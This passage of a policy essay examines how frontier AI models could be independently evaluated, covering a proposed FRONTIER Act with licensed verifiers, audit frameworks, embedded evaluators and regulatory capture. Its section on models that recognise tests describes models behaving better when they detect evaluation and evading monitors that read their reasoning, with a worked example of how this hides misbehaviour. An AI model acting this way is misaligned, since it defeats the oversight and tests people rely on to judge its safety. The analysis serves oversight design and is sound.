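| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a yearly auditor |
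| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed IVO |

A company has to meet both financial conditions to move up a tier, so a developer that had spent $20 billion on extremely capable models but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO. Financial thresholds measure danger only roughly, and the bill lets officials raise them but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to change the law to cover those companies.

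The yearly auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. A very large developer needs both examinations because a company can fully comply with a framework that is inadequate.

For the yearly audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the necessary records, staff and systems, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the government.

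### How a licensed IVO would work

The rules for IVOs are stricter. The process would run like this:

1. **Licensing.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. An applicant submits a plan with its test methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors and a way of keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary has to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
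2. **Appointment.** Each very large developer chooses and retains an IVO. For existing companies, the deadline is a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client.
3. **Access.** The IVO can ask for unredacted records, and for access to the staff and systems it needs. The developer may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO has to describe any important limits on its access in its report.
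4. **Reports.** The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A senior official of the IVO signs to certify that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.
5. **Response.** The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. The developer has 30 days from receiving the original report to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and to publish a redacted version of the report.
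6. **Updates.** If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether someone can reproduce the IVO's findings.

If an IVO delivers a report on March 1 that finds weak protection against model theft, the developer must answer by March 15. If the developer takes the full time, the IVO's opinion is due by March 22 and the response to the government by March 31. The Under Secretary, however, will have known about the weakness since March 1, whereas the companies in the Ketek trial gave the FDA no such warning.

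The IVO looks at precautions against "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

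The standard for passing is much vaguer. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. An IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a mass poisoning. That requires a judgment about what the public should tolerate as well as a technical one, though the Under Secretary could narrow the question by regulation.

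### Stopping a dangerous model

An IVO can't itself stop a model, but if it determines that inadequate precautions pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so the limit would not apply while it was still investigating.

The Secretary can then issue a provisional order restricting the development, release or internal use of the model. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after making a new finding. Anyone bound by an order who breaks it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go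 to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

### Licences and immunity

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete or if it failed in its duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out. This would give an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds. The FAA, by comparison, needs no specific grounds to remove a DER.

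A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses caused when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. The only exception would be for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A person must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

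Suppose an IVO skips its biological tests to save money and signs a favourable report, and a terrorist then uses the model's help to kill 60 people. The families would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's conduct met every part of that definition, and carelessness would not be enough. If an attack destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied. They could still sue the developer, because the immunity does not cover developers.

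The argument for immunity is that a small evaluator could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer, so few qualified bodies would apply for a licence without protection. But this bill protects much more than honest mistakes. It forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting anything material, yet its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. General laws against lying to the government would presumably still apply. An IVO that was merely careless would risk little beyond losing its licence.

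### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares METR's inquiry with the European code, the White House accord and the two kinds of examination in the FRONTIER Act.

| | METR inquiry | European code | White House accord | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | OpenAI | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
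| Who pays | No fee; OpenAI gave credits | Normally the developer | Not specified | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| Who licenses the evaluator | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The Under Secretary |
| Who sees the report | OpenAI, then the public after redactions | The developer and the AI Office | The board committee | The developer, then the government and public | The Under Secretary and developer together; the public after redactions |
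| Who can stop the model | OpenAI | The European Commission | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce |

The developer selects the evaluator in every column. The FRONTIER Act would limit the choice to licensed IVOs, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this choice matters a great deal. The ban on pay that depends on results appears only in the bill's section on yearly audits, so the Under Secretary would need to write a similar rule for IVOs. The bill requires GAO to report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence from the industry.

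### Arguments over a national standard

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act stress that it would leave most AI companies alone. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored it, argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Obernolte says the bill would protect the public from catastrophe and give developers clear rules. According to the sponsors' summary, it would also avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

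The bill would do this by barring states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that break the federal rules.

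This would probably override the audit requirement in Illinois. For the largest developers, the exchange looks favourable to the public because they would face an IVO with more access and at least two reports a year. It looks worse if the Commerce Department is slow to license anyone. The duty to retain an IVO starts only after the first licence is issued, and the bill sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to issue one, but the restriction on the states does not depend on that licence. Congress could fix this by letting states enforce their own audit laws until the first federal assessments begin.

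## Applying the aviation and drug-testing models to AI

People who want binding rules for AI often point to aircraft and medicines. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that frontier models should have to pass rigorous tests, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs do. The Decoder reported that he named the FAA as an example to follow. But the FAA delegates most of its findings to private engineers, many of whom work for the manufacturer, so anyone copying it has to decide how much to delegate.

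### Nine auditing systems

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied who does the checking in nine areas, most of them in the United States. Three were the certification of civil aircraft, the authorisation of radio devices and the approval of medical software. Another three were cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in large power systems. The rest were company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms.

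They split an audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, because different bodies can do each part. Their method for dividing up the work has three steps:

1. **Ask how critical the audit is.** An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, if outsiders could suffer serious harm, if the information is sensitive, or if the company's claims are expensive to verify. The more critical it is, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor that the government appoints.
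2. **Ask who could do it efficiently.** This depends on who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them. It matters most when the audit is less critical.
3. **Match each part of the audit to a suitable body.** A government might design a test, let a private firm run it, and judge the results itself.

Who should test an AI model depends partly on how much access the test requires. In a black-box test, the evaluator only sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer could. A white-box test also gives access to the model's internal workings, and a grey-box test gives partial access. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones. Private firms under public oversight could run the black-box tests and audit the developer's governance and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction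 as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this work, though they call the figure a rough first attempt.

The study describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a system is effective if the auditor suits the risk, but an arrangement can also become common because it is cheap or because nobody has revisited it. In aviation, Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as heavily involved in all three parts of the audit, yet private designees do most of the FAA's certification work. Both can be true because designees act in the FAA's name, but a government that copied only the formal structure could end up with very few employees who had read the evidence.

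They recommend that government AI institutes build expertise by carrying out audits themselves. This is still good advice, because the 787's battery failures showed what can happen when a regulator lacks expertise.

### Markets, assurance levels and a clearinghouse

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed giving private bodies a larger role. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

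Private regulators overseen by the government might keep up with the technology better than a government rulebook. But companies would choose their own regulator, as drivers in New York choose their testing station, so the government has to be able to spot the lenient ones. It can do this for frequent harms such as fraud by counting them. But for a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years, a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for decades.

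In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus more on how far an audit should be trusted, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while those at the higher levels assume less and examine the whole company.

- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice when they wrote in January 2026. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
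- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

The levels are useful because "independently audited" can describe anything from a week of reading documents to a search for fraud. They also show that a developer determined to lie to its auditors might succeed today. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies.

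In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh suggest a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer expecting a bad report could presumably stay out unless another law required an audit.

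| | Who does the testing | Who chooses the tester | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Public bodies for critical model tests, private firms for much of the rest | Possibly the government, from a pool | Taxpayers and industry |
| Hadfield and Clark | Licensed private regulators | The developer | The developer |
| Brundage and colleagues | Accredited private auditors | Not settled, but standard terms should prevent shopping around | Not settled; they want alternatives to payment by the developer |
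| Federation of American Scientists | Accredited private auditors | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in |

A government could combine several of these, for example by having a clearinghouse assign auditors and requiring each report to state its assurance level.

### Nobody has settled the pass mark

The DER who approved the floor-beam repair knew that the joint had to withstand 1.5 times its expected load. The generic tablet had to fall between 80 and 125 percent of the original. An AI evaluator has no comparable threshold for the chance that a model will deceive its developer or escape its control.

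Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI safety. She says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. A company may report good scores on an alignment benchmark when training has only taught the model to do well on that benchmark. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses and publishing as much of their evidence as they can.

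Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, since an evaluator that had to explain its methods would find it harder to hide a lenient investigation. And rival developers could learn from one another's safety work, which they have trouble sharing privately.

Aviation standards have also rested on doubtful assumptions. The FAA's bird-strike speed was open to dispute, and no good research supported the four-second assumption about pilots. But engineers had decades of flights and accidents to help them correct such mistakes. AI developers have had far less time, and nobody wants to wait for the worst accidents to happen in order to learn from them. For now, if a licensing body demanded a simple pass or fail, the evaluator would probably give a confident verdict that it couldn't justify.

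### Models change after the test

An aircraft's type certificate covers a particular design, and the manufacturer needs approval to change that design. AI developers can change a model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time, and customers find new uses for the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

One proposal is to attach conditions to each finding and let it lapse when a condition no longer holds. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, assuming it has no internet access. If the developer later connects it, the finding would expire automatically. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for smaller changes.

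Boeing's experience suggests that conditions on a finding will work only if somebody has a duty to report changes or the evaluator can see them directly. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, the FAA didn't reconsider it because the office that had delegated its review didn't know about the change.

Models are easier to check than medicines in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model indefinitely, while blood samples deteriorate. A regulator could also record a cryptographic hash of the tested model, a short fingerprint calculated from its files that changes if anyone alters them. The regulator could then confirm that the model on sale is the one the evaluator tested. This check wouldn't cover the surrounding software unless the regulator recorded a hash of that too.

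A faulty aircraft generally endangers people when it flies, but an AI model can cause damage while its developer is still working on it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in making this argument because it was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is correct.

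### Models that recognise tests

A metal bracket behaves the same way on a test rig as in an airliner, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety document published with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR raised a similar concern earlier that year about Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by PulseAugur.

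A larger number of tests doesn't solve this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. (The figures are invented.) Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be

0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.004

or 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true rate. In 1,000 tests, the evaluator would expect to see four cases instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong number.

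The closest industrial precedent is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company admitted in 2015 that they contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the people responsible and for relevant documents. During training, an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may be misled as badly as the regulator.

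Evaluators can respond by studying how the model behaves outside tests, for example in records of staff using it for ordinary work. They can also look in its reasoning or internal workings for signs that it recognises tests. Both methods need access that customers don't have, which supports Stein and colleagues' view that the most important tests go deeper than questions and answers. A clean result from a black-box test should count for less if the evaluator can't say how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

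### Secrets, scarce experts and few clients

Drug companies give the FDA data that their competitors never see, so secrecy by itself doesn't prevent good regulation. It becomes a problem when the public is the only audience outside the company. In November 2026 METR published its most detailed study yet of a developer's internal work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying that the details could speed up other AI developers. This may well be true, but readers can't check that reason or the conclusions, though a regulator with the full report could.

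Thieves can also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that held a copy of an unreleased model would be a more attractive target. It therefore makes sense for evaluators to work on the developer's premises, as long as the developer can't use security as an excuse to withhold evidence.

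Funding for evaluation is growing quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Skilled people are harder to find, and many of those who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or have friends there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

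The small number of clients makes this worse, because evaluators can't easily replace a frontier developer. A job or takeover offer can influence an evaluator more than a fee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a rule on conflicts of interest should still cover takeover talks.

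### Ten reports a year

With so few developers, a regulator can't rely on the kind of sampling that might work for thousands of factories or vehicle-testing stations. The following example rests on four assumptions:

- Five developers each need two reports a year, which makes ten reports.
- Each report has a 5 percent chance of being false.
- A re-check catches 60 percent of false reports.
- The reports and the re-checks are independent of one another.

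If the regulator re-checks all ten, the detection formula from earlier gives

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.60)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

The chance of finding even one false report in a year is only about 26 percent, mainly because there is often none to find. The chance that all ten reports are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The table compares the 26 percent figure with the results of re-checking two reports chosen at random and of a deeper review that catches 90 percent of false reports.

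| | Two of ten, 60% caught | All ten, 60% caught | All ten, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a false report in a year | 6% | 26% | 37% |
| Chance of catching a particular false report | 12% | 60% | 90% |

The second row is the relevant one for an evaluator thinking of signing a false report. Under the simple condition used earlier, honesty is more profitable for an evaluator with five equal clients only if the chance of being caught is above 20 percent. Re-checking two reports out of ten leaves the chance below that threshold, while re-checking all ten raises it well above.

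The regulator also wouldn't learn much about the system as a whole from sampling. If all ten re-checks found no false reports, the true share of false reports could still be as high as 43 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that figure would take many more years of clean results, and by then the models and methods would have changed. A regulator would do better to measure the evaluators' skill directly, for example by giving them a model secretly trained to misbehave and seeing whether they notice.

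Reviewing every report in depth may be feasible because there are so few. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. Ten reviews of that size would take 275 person-weeks, or roughly six people working for a year. METR studied only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so a complete review would need many more people. But even if the ten reviews needed ten times as many people, that would be about 60, far fewer than a large regulator employs.

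A deep review can also find problems other than false claims. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined part of a risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. One of the problems was a small staff survey with imprecise questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who only repeated Anthropic's calculations could have missed both points.

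Sampling is still useful within a report. An agent can produce thousands of transcripts, and reviewers can read a random selection of them in full. But the regulator should include every developer in its review.

### Three ways to arrange the testing

The three designs in the table overlap because the first concerns where evaluators work and the other two concern who selects them. Anthropic, for example, chose the evaluators who now work inside it, but a government could assign evaluators to work there.

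| | Main benefit | Likely failure | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the developer | They see training and internal use as they happen | They lose access or become too close to the company | More redactions, refused requests, evaluators taking jobs with the developer |
| Outside firms the developer chooses | Quick to set up, with specialised skills | Developers favour lenient firms | A change of firm after a critical report, narrower scope, results just inside the limits |
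| Testers the government assigns | The developer can't punish an honest report | Too few qualified testers, or political interference | Unfilled posts, late reports, waivers, overruled findings without published reasons |

**Evaluators inside the developer.** In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and in November he proposed requiring all frontier developers by law to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Another principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei therefore sees embedded evaluators as an addition to outside tests.

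The arrangement resembles an ODA in that the people who check the product work beside those who build it. METR's staff are more independent than ODA unit members, since they work for METR, which took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But they have less power, because they have no government authority.

The access has already been useful. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain claim in the private version of the report, where the company called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Someone with only the public version would not have known about this difference.

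The obvious objection is that the developer can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't really independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but the comparison is weak as long as the scheme is voluntary, because a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. Still, a law would have to protect the evaluators' access before anyone could depend on it.

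OpenAI's version shows how the terms can narrow. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, another research organisation. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

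The restriction on interviews is the most worrying of these terms. Cashton Briscoe's account of the Cetero laboratory mattered because it came from an insider and contradicted what the company was telling people. Embedded evaluators should be free to take such an account to a regulator, even if they can't publish it. Their work could also fail less visibly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. A regulator could check for that lack of influence by asking each developer which decisions it had changed because of a finding.

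A developer can choose and hire an outside firm within weeks, without waiting for Congress to create an agency, and can look for the particular skill it needs. For instance, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as well as METR and Accenture. Several competing firms could also produce better methods than a single government laboratory.

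The evidence from Gujarat and New York suggests that the market will reward AI evaluators for leniency as well as skill. An evaluator can be lenient without inventing results, by agreeing to skip a difficult question, accepting the developer's interpretation of an odd transcript, or describing a weakness in mild language. As with Monsanto and the rats' tumours, the argument may be over the wording of a conclusion, which a regulator can't easily test.

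Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic plans to pay Accenture to evaluate it, but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic would hurt it less than it would hurt a small specialist. But Accenture also earns money by helping companies use AI, and a damaging report about a leading model could hurt that business. The total it earns from AI developers may therefore be a better measure of its independence than the evaluation fee.

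If governments let developers choose their evaluators, they could require each developer to disclose every evaluator it approached, including those it didn't hire, and to explain why it changed firms. Generic-drug companies already have to submit their failed bioequivalence studies for much the same reason. A regulator could also compare results across evaluation firms. If one firm's clients keep scoring slightly below the level that would trigger extra safeguards, the regulator should check the original data, because factory pollution readings in Gujarat showed the same pattern.

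**Having the government assign testers** addresses the financial conflict of interest most directly, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. The government could use its own staff at CAISI or assign private firms through a clearinghouse.

The main constraint is the shortage of qualified testers, as it would be for any new technology. If every firm that understands the model already works for its developer, the government might have to waive its own rules on conflicts of interest or accept a weaker test. Appointing a tester could also take so long that the developer has trained its next model before the report arrives. Assigning testers for longer periods would reduce these delays.

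Government control can also introduce bias. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It proposes letting accredited private auditors do the technical work. But officials would still oversee the clearinghouse, so an administration friendly or hostile to a company might try to influence the assignments. Publishing the list of eligible testers and the result of each draw would make this harder, as would requiring officials who overrule a tester to explain why in writing.

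Of the three designs, assigning testers with a legal right to work inside the developer would keep the most important benefits, but it would also cost the most and depend on people who are in short supply. A government that can't yet staff this design could start with the two or three developers whose models pose the greatest risk and let the others choose from licensed firms in the meantime.

### The charge of regulatory capture

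Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can benefit from demanding rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

Sacks argues for fewer rules, but some critics with a similar suspicion want stronger regulation, written by someone other than the AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to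 design it.

Amodei replies that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. This is a good argument for making the rules compulsory, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because compulsory rules can still favour the companies that helped write them.

The content of the proposals is a better answer to the charge that AI companies only want regulation to keep rivals out. Amodei would let the government block Anthropic's own releases and even its internal training runs, which a company with only that motive would be unlikely to request. Anthropic also wants state rules to remain in force unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's framework looks more vulnerable to the charge. The Institute for Security and Technology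 (2026) found that it described how federal law would override state law far more fully than how to measure risks or set up the institutions to assess them. A law based on that framework could remove existing rules before the replacement worked.

Financial thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act partly address the worry about small rivals, since most AI companies would never face the heaviest duties. The worry applies more strongly to another of Amodei's principles, a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Such a limit could help whichever company was ahead when it began, though it would also stop that company from using its best model to extend its lead. Mandatory testing doesn't depend on such a limit, so Congress could require testing and debate the limit separately.

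Capture can also happen after a good law passes. Regulators and evaluators who deal with the same five companies every week may come to share the companies' view of what is reasonable, much as FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Cooling-off periods reduce the influence of a possible future job, but they do nothing about friendship or shared assumptions. Including some reviewers from outside the AI industry, such as experts in aviation safety or clinical trials, would help because they would be less likely to accept a practice just because all the developers follow it.
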